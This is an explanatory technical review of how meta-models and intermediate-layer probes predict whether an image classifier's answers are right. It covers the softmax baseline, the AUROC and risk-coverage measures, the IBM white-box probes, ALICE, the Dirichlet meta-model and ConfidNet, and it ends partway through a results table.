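# Predicting whether a neural network will succeed: meta-models and intermediate-layer features

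## What it means to predict a network's success with a second model

Failure prediction means estimating whether a trained neural network's answer for a particular input is right. Researchers also study it under the names misclassification detection, selective classification and confidence estimation. It is useful because a hospital, for example, could send a network's doubtful diagnoses to a doctor and accept the rest. One way to get such estimates is to train a second model, called the meta-model, on a record of the original network's right and wrong answers. The original network is called the base network. The meta-model gives each new answer a numerical confidence score, which should be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

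A meta-model can use the base network's output alone, or it can also use the values that the network computes in its intermediate layers. Using these values requires access to the network's internals, and there are many of them to store and process for every input. They are worth using only if they improve the prediction enough to justify the extra work.

### From layers to a confidence score

A neural network is a chain of functions, its layers. The first layer transforms the input x (the pixels of a photograph, say), the next transforms that result, and so on through n layers:

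F(x) = fₙ( … f₂( f₁(x) ) … )

Each hidden layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, and this list is the layer's hidden state. A language model computes a separate hidden state for each token (a word or piece of a word) at each layer. The last hidden layer, called the penultimate layer, feeds a final step that computes a raw score, or logit, for each possible answer.

The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. With D classes and logits z₁ to z_D, class i gets

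pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / ( exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_D) )

Softmax turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 for three classes into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network's answer is the class with the highest probability, and that probability, 0.67, is the maximum softmax probability. Using it as a confidence score takes no extra computation, because the network already produces it.

The top probability is also misleading if taken at face value. The exponential magnifies small differences between logits, so raising the top logit from 2 to 4 can raise its probability from 0.67 to 0.94. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average top probability of 91%. On real test images that their networks misclassified, the average top probability was 86% for handwritten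 digits (MNIST), 80% for small colour photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10) and 66% for similar photographs in a hundred classes (CIFAR-100).

Right answers, however, tended to get even higher probabilities. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher probability 97% of the time on MNIST, 93% on CIFAR-10 and 87% on CIFAR-100. This frequency is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the most common measure in this field. An uninformative score has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has 1.

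### The recipe for a meta-model

To build a meta-model, researchers freeze the trained base network and run it on labelled examples that it did not train on. They mark each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. They then train a classifier to predict these marks from features such as the base network's softmax probabilities or a hidden state. Logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum of the features through an S-shaped curve, is often enough. The classifier's estimate of the probability that an answer is right is the confidence score. Researchers then test the meta-model on examples that neither model has trained on.

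One variation is ConfidNet, which replaces the 0-or-1 mark with the probability that the base network gave to the true class. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) compared it with other methods.

The base network, the meta-model and the final test should each use separate examples. A base network has already fitted its own training examples, so it gets nearly all of them right, and with unusually high probabilities. A meta-model trained on those results would see hardly any failures, and those few would differ from the failures that come later. Testing the meta-model on its own training examples would similarly overstate its accuracy. Speech researchers adopted this separation early on. In *A Probabilistic Approach to Confidence Estimation and Evaluation*, Gillick, Ito and Young used three disjoint sets of recordings, one for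 the speech recogniser, one for the confidence model and one for the test. The drawback is that the base network cannot learn from the examples set aside for the meta-model. Separating the examples also does not protect against distribution shift, a difference between the data a model trained on and the data it meets in use.

Even with a proper split, an accurate base network gives the second model few failures to learn from. On test sets of 10,000 images each, Hendrycks and Gimpel's networks misclassified 169 images in MNIST (1.69%), 496 in CIFAR-10 (4.96%) and about 2,070 in CIFAR-100 (20.7%). Halving the base network's error rate doubles the number of labelled examples needed to collect the same number of failures.

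The rarity of errors also makes accuracy a poor measure of a meta-model. On MNIST, a meta-model that always predicts "right" is accurate 98.3% of the time but catches no errors. AUROC avoids this problem, since a constant score gets only 0.5, but it can still make a meta-model look better than it is. The softmax score had an AUROC of 0.97 on MNIST, yet when Hendrycks and Gimpel used it to flag errors, only about 48% of the flagged answers were errors, averaged over all thresholds. That is far better than the 1.7% expected from random flagging, but it still means about one false alarm for every error caught.

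### Probes, and what a hidden state can offer

The usual tool for examining hidden states is the probe, a small classifier that takes one layer's activations as input. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained probes to predict the task's own label, such as the object in a photograph. Given the activations hₖ of layer k, such a probe computes softmax(W hₖ + b). Training adjusts only the probe's weights W and offsets b, leaving the base network unchanged. Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers placed at many points at once.

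This is a class probe. When they attached class probes to ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, the error rate fell almost steadily with depth: 94% after the first block of layers, 51% after the thirteenth, 31% after the sixteenth and last. (The task was ImageNet, with a thousand classes, so 94% is already better than guessing.)

A correctness probe has the same form as a class probe, but it predicts whether the base network's answer is right. For a photograph of a cat that the network calls a dog, a class probe should output "cat", while a correctness probe should output "wrong". Alain and Bengio point out that probes can be trained on labels other than the task's own, such as the marks from the recipe above. A correctness probe is therefore a complete meta-model, while a class probe is only part of one. The class probe is still useful because it learns from every labelled example,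 not mainly from the scarce failures.

Chen, Navrátil and colleagues (2019) name the two levels of access in *Confidence Scoring Using Whitebox Meta-models with Linear Classifier Probes*. Their black-box meta-model uses only the base network's output. The term also fits a meta-model that receives the input as well, as long as it has no access to the intermediate layers. A white-box meta-model also uses the intermediate layers, and their version collects class probes from all of them. The natural measure of the benefit of this extra access is the added value, which is the AUROC of a meta-model that uses both output and hidden states minus the AUROC of one that uses the output alone.

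In principle, using a network's hidden states as well as its output should never make its success harder to predict. Each layer computes its result from the layer before, so it can lose information about the input but cannot add any. This is called the data processing inequality. The hidden states must therefore contain all the information the output has about the chance of success, and perhaps some that the last step discarded.

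But Alain and Bengio use the same inequality to make nearly the opposite point. The pixels contain the most information, yet the probes close to them did worst. Information is useful only if a simple classifier can extract it after training on a limited number of examples. The last block of ResNet-50 produces 7 × 7 × 2,048 activations per image, or just over 100,000. A probe with that many weights and only a few hundred failures to learn from can overfit and then do worse on new images than the single softmax score. Alain and Bengio pooled the activations of each channel, which left 2,048 numbers. For Inception v3, whose first layers have a few million activations, they used a fixed random subset. The theoretical guarantee therefore holds but is weak, and only experiments can show how much of the available information a meta-model recovers.

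### Ten predictions scored by hand

Suppose a base network answers ten questions and some method gives each answer a score. The table lists the answers from the highest score to the lowest. The fourth column shows how many errors result from accepting that answer and every answer above it. The last column shows the square of the score, which is used later.

| Answer | Score | Result | Errors among accepted | Score squared |
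|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | right | 0 of 1 | 0.98 |
| B | 0.97 | right | 0 of 2 | 0.94 |
| C | 0.95 | right | 0 of 3 | 0.90 |
| D | 0.92 | wrong | 1 of 4 | 0.85 |
| E | 0.90 | right | 1 of 5 | 0.81 |
| F | 0.85 | right | 1 of 6 | 0.72 |
| G | 0.80 | right | 1 of 7 | 0.64 |
| H | 0.70 | wrong | 2 of 8 | 0.49 |
| I | 0.65 | right | 2 of 9 | 0.42 |
| J | 0.55 | wrong | 3 of 10 | 0.30 |

Seven answers are right and three are wrong, which gives 7 × 3 = 21 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The AUROC is the fraction of these pairs in which the right answer has the higher score. Of the wrong answers, D has three right answers scored above it, H has six and J has all seven. The total is 16 of 21 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.76.

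If only the top seven answers are accepted, one of them, D, is wrong, so the error rate is 1 in 7, or 14%, compared with 30% for all ten. Each row of the table gives the share of answers accepted (the coverage) and the error rate among them (the risk). Plotting the rows gives the risk-coverage curve. The average of the ten error rates, roughly the area under that curve, is 0.15. Random ordering would give 0.30 on average, and a perfect ordering, with all three errors at the bottom, would give 0.06. The average cannot reach zero because accepting all ten answers includes the three errors.

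Jaeger and colleagues argue for using this area as the main measure because a worse system can have a higher AUROC. Suppose a method changes the base network so that answer I in the table, which has a low score of 0.65, becomes wrong. There are now 6 × 4 = 24 pairs, the right answer has the higher score in 21 of them, and the AUROC rises to 0.88. It rises because the new error's low score makes it easy to spot. The area under the risk-coverage curve increases from 0.15 to 0.17, correctly reflecting the worse performance. When every meta-model in a comparison uses the same frozen base network, this problem disappears and the AUROC is a fair measure.

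Neither number depends on calibration, which is whether the scores can be read as probabilities. If they are calibrated, about 80% of the answers with a score near 0.8 are right. The scores in the table average 0.83, but only 70% of the answers are right, and the bottom three average 0.63, but only one of them is right. Squaring every score fixes most of this. The overall average drops to 0.71, the top seven average 0.83 with 86% right, and the bottom three average about 0.4 with 33% right. Squaring doesn't change the order of the answers, so the AUROC is still 16 of 21 and the top seven still contain the same single error.

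Someone who only wants to send the three most doubtful cases to a human needs a good ranking, but deciding whether a given case carries more than a 5% risk of error also requires calibration. Standard calibration methods do little to improve the ranking. Chen and colleagues note that methods such as isotonic regression, which fits a never-decreasing curve from scores to success rates, will not reorder the answers. Temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one constant before the softmax, can reorder them, but when the researchers tried it, the scores separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as before.

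### Where the idea came from

Speech recognition had meta-models in the 1990s. Weintraub, Beaufays and colleagues (1997), in *Neural-Network Based Measures of Confidence for Word Recognition*, trained a neural network to predict whether each word in an automatic transcript was right. It used 13 features, including how well the sound fitted the word and how much weight the word had in the recogniser's alternative transcripts. The recogniser got only about half of the words right, so always guessing "right" gave an error rate of 48.89%. The network reduced this to 27.70%.

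Gandrabur and Foster (2003), in *Confidence Estimation for Translation Prediction*, applied the method to a tool that suggests the next few words to a human translator. For the base model with the poorest probabilities, a small neural network raised the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.87. For two base models with better probabilities, the gain was under 0.01, and all three ended up with nearly the same AUROC. Much of a meta-model's apparent benefit may therefore come from correcting a poor confidence score. Blatz, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2004), in *Confidence estimation for machine translation*, judged single words and whole sentences translated from Chinese. They first had to propose several definitions of a correct translation, because the method depends on labeling outputs as correct or incorrect, and the right labels are not obvious in translation.

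Psychologists arrived at a similar design while trying to model human awareness. In *Know thyself*, Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans (2010) built second-order networks that place high or low bets on a first network's answers. In their simulation of a card-gambling task, the betting network takes the first network's hidden units as its input, so it is in effect a white-box meta-model. The results are modest as failure prediction. In another simulation, on artificial grammar, the betting network compared the first network's input with its output. After long training, 65% of its bets were good ones, whereas betting high every time would have scored 98% because the first network was right that often.

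Using a second model to predict a network's success was already an old idea when Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the maximum softmax probability as a baseline. Their baseline needs no second model, extra labels or access to hidden layers, and they presented it as something for later methods to beat.

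## Class probes at every layer of an image classifier

In 2018 Chen and colleagues, at IBM and Johns Hopkins University, tried to beat the maximum softmax probability with a meta-model that used every layer of an image classifier. Their meta-model, published in 2019, was much better than the softmax score when many of the training labels were wrong, but no better when the labels were clean. The networks and images were small by today's standards, but the experiment set the pattern for later work. Its best result has two possible explanations that are hard to separate.

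### From 17 probes to one score

The base network was a ResNet, built from a stack of similar blocks and trained to classify CIFAR-10 images. Chen and colleagues split the dataset's 50,000 training images into 30,000 for the base network, 10,000 for the meta-model and 10,000 for tuning. The smaller training set reduced the base network's test accuracy to 90.4%, from the 92.5% that the same design reaches when trained on all 50,000 images.

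They then froze the base network and trained 17 class probes, one after each block and one on the final output. Probe i outputs ŷᵢ, a list of ten class probabilities, so together the probes produce 170 numbers per image.

Each probe's list of probabilities follows the base network's ranking of the classes, with the top class first and the runner-up second. Suppose the base network classifies a photograph as a dog, with cat as the runner-up, and the probe at layer 14 assigns 0.1 to dog and 0.7 to cat. That probe's list then begins 0.1, 0.7. The first number is always the probability that the probe assigns to the base network's answer, so a low first number means disagreement, whatever the photograph shows. If the classes stayed in a fixed order, the meta-model would have to learn what disagreement looks like for each class separately.

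The meta-model G turns the sorted lists into a confidence score, z = G(ŷ₁, …, ŷ₁₇). The simpler of two versions is logistic regression, with one weight in θ for each of the 170 numbers:

z = eˢ / (1 + eˢ), where s = θ · [ŷ₁ ŷ₂ … ŷ₁₇]

The other is a gradient boosting machine, which adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors the earlier trees left. Unlike logistic regression, it can learn that an input matters only in combination with another. Small neural networks did about as well as the boosted trees in this role. Adding a hidden layer of 100 units to the linear probes made many of the early ones more accurate but didn't improve the meta-model.

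The probes and the meta-model were trained on the same 10,000 images, which is a weakness because the meta-model could learn to rely on the probes too much. At about 90% accuracy, those images also include fewer than 1,000 failures.

### Clean labels and corrupted labels

Chen and colleagues ran the experiment once with the original labels and once after changing a random 30% of labels to a different class. The test labels stayed correct. They repeated each test with the CIFAR-100 test images mixed in. These show objects from a hundred other classes, so a network that can output only the ten CIFAR-10 classes gets them all wrong. The AUROCs were as follows.

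| Method | Clean labels | 30% corrupted | Clean, CIFAR-100 mixed in | 30% corrupted, CIFAR-100 mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Black-box, logistic regression | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Black-box, boosted trees | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| White-box, logistic regression | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| White-box, boosted trees | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.84 |

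With clean labels, adding the hidden layers did not help boosted trees and made logistic regression worse. Chen and colleagues tried other forms of regularisation but found no satisfactory explanation for the drop. Overfitted probes are one possible cause. Setting images aside for a meta-model would have lowered accuracy by two points with no benefit when the labels were clean.

With corrupted labels, the white-box meta-model with boosted trees beat the softmax score by 0.14. The black-box version, which uses all ten output probabilities, beat it by 0.06, so the hidden layers added 0.08. With the CIFAR-100 images mixed in, they added 0.07.

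Chen and colleagues set each method's threshold so that it accepted 70% of the right answers. With the white-box score, 95% of the accepted answers were right, compared with 87% for the softmax score. For every 1,000 right answers accepted, a user would therefore accept about 53 wrong ones with the white-box score and 149 with the softmax score. When they added the CIFAR-100 images without changing the thresholds, the percentages of accepted answers that were right fell to 71% and 54%. They reasonably describe the white-box score's smaller fall as a form of robustness, but 29% of the answers it accepted were still wrong.

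### Which labels were wrong

The published description of the noisy condition mentions corruption only in the meta-model's training set and the tuning set, but the base network's 30,000 training labels must have been noisy too. The base network's accuracy fell from 90.4% to 77.4%, whereas it should have barely moved if the network had trained on clean labels. An earlier version of the paper also says that the noise went into the data for both models. The result is therefore about a network that bad labels had damaged during training. It doesn't show that hidden layers help when the base network is sound and only the meta-model has bad labels.

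The meta-model's training data was less reliable than "30% noise" suggests. Suppose the base network classifies 7,740 of the meta-model's 10,000 images correctly. About 2,320 of those images have corrupted labels, so the network's correct answers on them are marked "wrong". Nearly all of its 2,260 incorrect answers are also marked "wrong", so more than half of the "wrong" marks are false.

It may seem surprising that a meta-model could learn anything from such marks, but random noise mostly leaves the ranking alone. If an answer has probability p of being right, its probability of being marked right is

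0.7p + 0.033(1 − p)

The 0.033 is the chance that a corrupted label matches the network's wrong answer. The probability that an answer is marked correct rises with p, so with enough data a meta-model trained on the noisy marks would rank the answers in the same order as one trained on true marks. Human labelling errors are more likely to change the ranking, because they cluster in ambiguous images and in classes that people confuse.

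### Depth or a second opinion

To find out where the improvement came from, Chen and colleagues measured how much the boosted trees relied on each of the 170 numbers. With clean labels, the most important numbers came from the end of the network, especially layer 17, and belonged to the base network's top two classes. With corrupted labels, importance shifted to layers 12 to 16. The earlier version of the paper reports a less consistent pattern. When only the base network had noisy labels, layers 6, 8, 10 and 11 became important. When both models had noisy labels, the last two layers stayed important, but now for the base network's three lowest-ranked classes.

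One explanation is that the last layers fit the wrong labels while earlier layers kept a sounder representation of the image. But the probes were also trained on 10,000 images that the base network had never seen, and because they are linear, they are less able than a deep network to memorise wrong labels. The meta-model could have benefited from having these additional classifiers, regardless of depth. A separate small classifier trained on the same 10,000 images might have provided a similar benefit without access to the hidden layers. None of the five methods in the table tests this, since the black-box meta-models used those images only to learn when to trust the base network's output.

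Later work on noisy labels provides some evidence for depth. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks on corrupted labels and then fitted probes with the same images and corrupted labels, so the probes had no information that the networks lacked. Their probe describes each class by a subspace of a layer's activations and assigns a new image to the class whose subspace makes the smallest angle with the image's activations at that layer. In eight combinations of network and dataset, at noise levels from 20% to 80%, the best layer's probe was almost always more accurate on test images than the network. In one network trained on MNIST with 80% noise, probes on later layers classified over 80% of test images correctly, while the network classified 34% correctly.

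The only exception is the case closest to the IBM experiment. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 20% noise, the best probe was slightly less accurate than the network. At 40% noise, its accuracy was about 20% higher than the network's in relative terms. Ketha and Ramaswamy drew the new labels from all ten classes, including the original one, so these levels correspond to 18% and 36% wrong labels, on either side of the 30% in the IBM experiment. They also chose the best layer by its test accuracy, which slightly overstates how well the probes do. They trained without common safeguards such as early stopping, so the noisy labels probably harmed the networks more and left the probes more to recover. Depth alone might therefore have given Chen and colleagues anywhere from no gain to a substantial one.

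Other studies also found the damage near the end of the network. *Towards Robust Learning with Different Label Noise Distributions* (2019) attached linear probes after each of the four blocks of a ResNet-18 and tested how useful the features were for another task. Noisy labels made the last block's features worse but did not harm the earlier ones, even in a network that had memorised its wrong labels. *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022) reports a similar split in networks trained on random labels with data augmentation (altered copies of each image). Probes found almost no trace of the random labels until the final part of the network, where information about the true classes dropped sharply. These findings fit the shift from layer 17 to layers 12 to 16.

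Fresh labels help too, though. When Ketha and Ramaswamy refitted their probes with the true labels, the largest relative gain for the ResNet-18 rose from 119% to 229%. In *How Does a Neural Network's Architecture Impact Its Robustness to Noisy Labels?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model on a network's hidden states using a small set of correct labels. This model could predict well even when the network itself had a large test error. In one task, the network had to find the largest number of connections at any node of a graph, but random noise averaging 10 was added to every training label. The network's answers were far off, yet its hidden states still arranged the graphs in line with the true values, and correct labels were needed to turn that information into correct answers.

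In the IBM experiment, 30% of the probes' training labels were also wrong. *Self-Ensemble Post Learning for Noisy Domain Generalization* (2025) suggests how much this can lower accuracy. Its probes reached 83.2% accuracy on shifted data when they trained on all the noisy labels, and 85.2% when they used the suspect images without their labels.

Both explanations are probably partly right. The hidden layers had kept information about the classes that the damaged output no longer reflected, and fresh labels helped the probes recover it. Either way, the improvement came from repairing a poor classifier, which would explain why there was no improvement when the classifier was good.

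### ALICE: checking the answer against one probe

Rajendran and LeVine (2019), in *Accurate Layerwise Interpretable Competence Estimation*, kept the class probe and dropped the trained meta-model. Their score, ALICE, is a product of two factors:

score(x) = maxⱼ (1 − CDFⱼ(dⱼ)) × Σⱼ 1[ E(f(x), cⱼ) < δ ] · p̂(cⱼ | x)

The factor on the left measures how typical the image is. The distance dⱼ is measured between the image's hidden state and the centre of class j, adjusted for how widely that class spreads in each direction. The expression 1 − CDFⱼ(dⱼ) is the share of class j's training examples that lie farther from that centre. In the sum, p̂(cⱼ | x) is a class probe's probability for class j, and the bracket equals 1 when the base network's output f(x) would be acceptable if j were the true class. The user chooses the error measure E and the tolerance δ.

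If an answer can only be right or wrong, the sum in the formula reduces to the probability that the class probe assigns to the base network's answer. If the network predicts "dog", the probe assigns dog a probability of 0.8, and 60% of the training dogs lie farther from the centre than this image does, then the score is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.

The method needs no record of failures, so it doesn't matter that failures are scarce. The typicality factor is unusual as a probability, because an ordinary dog, with half the training dogs farther out and half closer in, gets only about 0.5. Rajendran and LeVine nevertheless found the scores fairly well calibrated at every stage of training they tested.

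Rajendran and LeVine used only the penultimate layer in all their neural network experiments, because it gave the best results. They measured success by average precision, which also reaches 1 for a perfect ranking but isn't comparable with AUROC. They did not compare ALICE with the IBM meta-model. For VGG16, another image classifier, on CIFAR-100, ALICE scored 0.978 and the softmax score 0.975 when the network was well trained. When it was overtrained and only 28% accurate, the scores were 0.738 and 0.659. For a ResNet-50 on the same data, ALICE's advantage over the softmax score shrank from 0.19 after one pass through the training images to 0.01 after a hundred. Rajendran and LeVine note that the improvement falls as the base model gets more accurate.

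The second-opinion effect also appears in one of their tests on a model with no hidden layers. They trained a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, to recognise handwritten digits, and it got only 15% of them right. Its own confidence had an average precision of 0.14, compared with 0.98 for ALICE. ALICE's class probe had no hidden states to use, so it must have worked from the image itself. The probe was a better classifier evaluating the answers of a worse one, and in that situation it is better to use the probe's answers.

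The typicality factor helps ALICE detect unfamiliar images. Rajendran and LeVine mixed equal numbers of CIFAR-10 images and photographs of house numbers, then tested how well ALICE and the softmax score identified images from classes the network had been trained on. The softmax score had an average precision of 0.82, and ALICE had 0.97. Without the typicality factor, ALICE fell to 0.50, the level of guessing.

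### The Dirichlet meta-model

Shen, Bu and colleagues (2022; published 2023) returned to using several layers in *Post-hoc Uncertainty Learning using a Dirichlet Meta-Model*. Their method attaches small networks to up to four intermediate layers, joins the networks' outputs, and produces one positive number α for each class. These numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over lists of class probabilities. The average probability of class c is α_c/α₀, where α₀ is the sum of all the α's. The larger α₀ is, the more tightly the lists cluster around that average. With three classes, α's of 90, 5 and 5 and α's of 1.8, 0.1 and 0.1 both give the first class an average probability of 90%, but the larger α's represent far more certainty.

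For an image whose true class is y, training maximises

ψ(α_y) − ψ(α₀) − λ · KL( Dir(α) ‖ Dir(1, …, 1) )

The function ψ is close to a logarithm, so the first two terms reward a high probability for the true class. The last term penalises distance from a flat distribution, in which every list of probabilities is equally likely, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The meta-model is trained on the base network's training images and class labels, so training requires no extra data and no record of which predictions the base network got right.

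This makes it a new classifier built on the base network's layers. In the error-detection tests, Shen and colleagues had it predict whether its own answers were right, rather than the base network's. Its AUROC and that of the softmax score are therefore measured on different sets of errors, so small differences between them mean little.

Their comparison also included a new test of the IBM white-box method on clean data. The table shows AUROCs for detecting errors on three datasets and for telling CIFAR-10 images from two kinds of foreign images. LULA is a rival method that adds hidden units to a trained network and needs foreign images for training. The Dirichlet row uses the highest average class probability to detect errors and a measure of the distribution's spread to detect foreign images.

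| Method | Errors, MNIST | Errors, CIFAR-10 | Errors, CIFAR-100 | House numbers | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.967 | 0.921 | 0.868 | 0.863 | 0.873 |
| White-box class probes | 0.949 | 0.902 | 0.803 | 0.969 | 0.889 |
| LULA | 0.988 | 0.945 | 0.875 | 0.971 | 0.900 |
| Dirichlet meta-model | 0.974 | 0.922 | 0.858 | 1.000 | 0.981 |

The white-box probes detected errors less well than the plain softmax score on all three datasets, and the Dirichlet meta-model roughly matched it. The meta-model did better than the softmax score on another measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, which gives more weight to how many of the flagged answers are errors. The white-box probes were better than the softmax score at detecting foreign images, by 0.11 on house numbers but only 0.02 on Tiny ImageNet, whose everyday objects look more like CIFAR-10. A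 similar resemblance may explain why the CIFAR-100 images in the original experiment showed no benefit from the hidden layers when the labels were clean.

Using several layers clearly helped on this task. When Shen and colleagues attached their meta-model to the final layer only, its AUROC fell from 1.000 to 0.906 on house numbers and from 0.981 to 0.888 on Tiny ImageNet. They reason that a foreign image may resemble familiar ones at one level of detail but is unlikely to do so at every level. The meta-model also scored 1.000 on artificially damaged CIFAR-10 images, but this result deserves less weight because they chose when to stop training it using images with the same kinds of damage (blur, shuffled pixels and altered contrast).

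Largely the same researchers later questioned what the spread of such a distribution means. In *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) proved that this type of training pushes the distribution towards a target that doesn't depend on the amount of data. For the objective above, the target is α_c = 1 + p_c/λ, where p_c is the true probability of class c. With ten classes and the λ of 0.001 used for CIFAR-10, α₀ should be 1,010 for every familiar image, however hard it is and however many images the network has trained on. The spread therefore doesn't faithfully measure what the network has yet to learn. The researchers conclude that these methods are better understood as detectors of foreign data, which matches the pattern in the table.

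Detecting foreign images can even conflict with detecting errors, because a detector of foreign images should accept a familiar image that the network misclassifies. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024), in *A noisy elephant in the room*, tested 20 such detectors on 396 classifiers, most trained with noisy labels. The softmax score was typically no better than chance at telling misclassified familiar images from foreign ones, and only four of the 20 methods had a median AUROC of at least 0.6 on this task.

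Humblot-Renaux and colleagues' results also support the idea that hidden layers become more useful when training labels are wrong. GRAM, a detector that compares patterns of activations throughout the network with those of familiar images, had a best AUROC of 0.94 with clean CIFAR-10 labels, against 0.91 for the softmax score. With 40% of the labels changed at random, the figures were 0.88 and 0.80. But GRAM and the other detector that combined features from different depths worked well only on a ResNet. They often did worse than chance on an MLP-Mixer and a compact transformer, and the researchers could not explain why.

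## ConfidNet, and the benchmark in which the softmax score won

Chen and colleagues' class probes helped only when bad labels had damaged the base network. In 2019, French researchers published ConfidNet, a meta-model intended to beat the maximum softmax probability on undamaged networks too. It always did so in their own tests, though often by a small margin. Two larger comparisons in 2022 found that neither ConfidNet nor any of the competing methods consistently beat the softmax score.

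### The probability of the true class

The maximum softmax probability is often high even when the network's answer is wrong. *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposes using the true-class probability instead, which is the probability that the base network gave to the correct class. The two probabilities are equal when the network is right, and the true-class probability is lower when it is wrong.

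Suppose a network sorts photographs into cats, dogs and foxes, and gives these probabilities for four of them.

| Photograph | Cat | Dog | Fox | True class | Network's answer | Top probability | True-class probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.10 | cat | right | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.10 | dog | wrong | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | cat | right | 0.40 | 0.40 |
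| 4 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.18 | dog | wrong | 0.42 | 0.40 |

Two guarantees follow from the probabilities adding up to 1. If the true class has a probability above 1/2, every other class has less than 1/2, so the network's answer must be right. If the true class has a probability below 1/K, where K is the number of classes, some other class must have a higher probability because the average is 1/K, so the network's answer must be wrong.

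With three classes the thresholds are 0.5 and 0.33, which are enough to tell whether the network is right about photographs 1 and 2. Between the thresholds, the true-class probability doesn't determine whether the network is right. Photographs 3 and 4 have the same true-class probability, but the network is right about only one of them. This uncertain range runs from 0.1 to 0.5 with ten classes and from 0.01 to 0.5 with a hundred, and there is no such range with two. Corbière and colleagues found very little overlap between right and wrong answers in this range on CIFAR-10, possibly because modern networks tend to give one class nearly all the probability.

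The guarantees have limited practical use because computing the true-class probability requires knowing the true class, and anyone who knows it can check the network's answer directly. For a new image, a meta-model has to estimate the probability, and the guarantees don't cover the estimate.

It is possible to work out what the best estimate would be. ConfidNet learns by minimising squared error, which is smallest when the estimate equals the average true-class probability over the classes that the image might belong to. If the base network gives class k the probability pₖ, and the real chance of class k is qₖ, that average is

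q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + q_K p_K

If the base network's probabilities are accurate, each q equals the matching p, and the formula becomes the sum of the squared probabilities. That sum depends only on the output, so hidden states can improve the estimate only where they show that the base network's probabilities are wrong. For photographs 1 and 2, the sum of squares is 0.495. If the hidden state showed that the real chances were 0.2 for cat, 0.7 for dog and 0.1 for fox, the best estimate would fall to 0.315.

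### Training in two stages

ConfidNet takes the activations of the penultimate layer and passes them through five fully connected layers, which end in a single number between 0 and 1. In the first stage of training, the base network stays frozen and only these five layers learn. They minimise the average of

(ĉ − c)²

where ĉ is ConfidNet's output and c is the true-class probability.

In the second stage, the researchers copy the base network's earlier layers and train the copy together with ConfidNet's own layers. They use a low learning rate so that the copy doesn't drift far from the original, which stays frozen and still produces the answers.

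This second stage turns ConfidNet into a complete, separate network that takes the image as its input and no longer uses the base network's hidden states. Its builders need access to the base network's weights only once, to copy them. Running the copy doubles the computation for each image, as Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in an extended version of the work, *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models*.

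### Results against the softmax score

The table gives the 2019 results. Average precision for errors is roughly the share of flagged answers that are errors, averaged over all thresholds. In the last row, the base network labels each pixel of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on.

| Task and base network | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, ConfidNet | Average precision, softmax | Average precision, ConfidNet |
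|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 0.971 | 0.978 | 0.377 | 0.574 |
| MNIST, small convolutional network | 0.986 | 0.988 | 0.351 | 0.459 |
| House numbers (SVHN), small convolutional network | 0.932 | 0.934 | 0.482 | 0.507 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 0.915 | 0.921 | 0.454 | 0.499 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG16 | 0.857 | 0.863 | 0.720 | 0.737 |
| Street scenes (CamVid), SegNet | 0.844 | 0.850 | 0.485 | 0.505 |

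ConfidNet was ahead in every row, but its AUROC was never more than 0.007 higher. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC rose from 0.9153 to 0.9212. The large gain on MNIST appears only in average precision, which is much more sensitive when errors are rare. If a network gets 9,800 of 10,000 digits right, moving an error ahead of 98 right answers in the queue for human review raises that error's contribution to the AUROC by only 0.01, but the reviewer reaches it 98 images sooner.

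The 2020 version repeats the tests on images of digits and objects five times and averages the results. ConfidNet's gain in average precision for the simplest MNIST network shrank from 0.20 to 0.12, mainly because the softmax score did better than in the original run. On CIFAR-10, ConfidNet improved modestly on the softmax score, raising the AUROC from 0.912 to 0.921 and lowering the average error rate among accepted answers from 1.27% to 1.18%.

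Some of ConfidNet's gains came from fine-tuning a second network rather than from the base network's hidden states. On CIFAR-100, ConfidNet without the second stage of training had an average precision of 0.713, the same as the softmax score. Fine-tuning the copied layers raised it to 0.736, so that stage accounted for the whole improvement. In the 2019 run, the first stage alone gave a small gain, from 0.720 to 0.727. The penultimate layer was more useful on MNIST. For the small convolutional network, the first stage raised average precision from 0.361 to 0.445, and fine-tuning added only another 0.01.

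Corbière and colleagues also tested Trust Score, an earlier method that compares an image's distance to the network's chosen class with its distance to the nearest other class. It beat the softmax score on the simplest MNIST network, but on CIFAR-10 its AUROC was 0.885, against 0.915 for softmax. They suggest that distances become less meaningful when there are many dimensions.

### Too few errors to learn from

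Corbière and colleagues trained ConfidNet on the same images as the base network, although the two sets are usually kept separate. They also tried training it on the 10% of images they had held out. The table shows average precision for errors, using the five-run averages from 2020.

| Task and base network | Softmax | ConfidNet, base network's training images | ConfidNet, held-out images |
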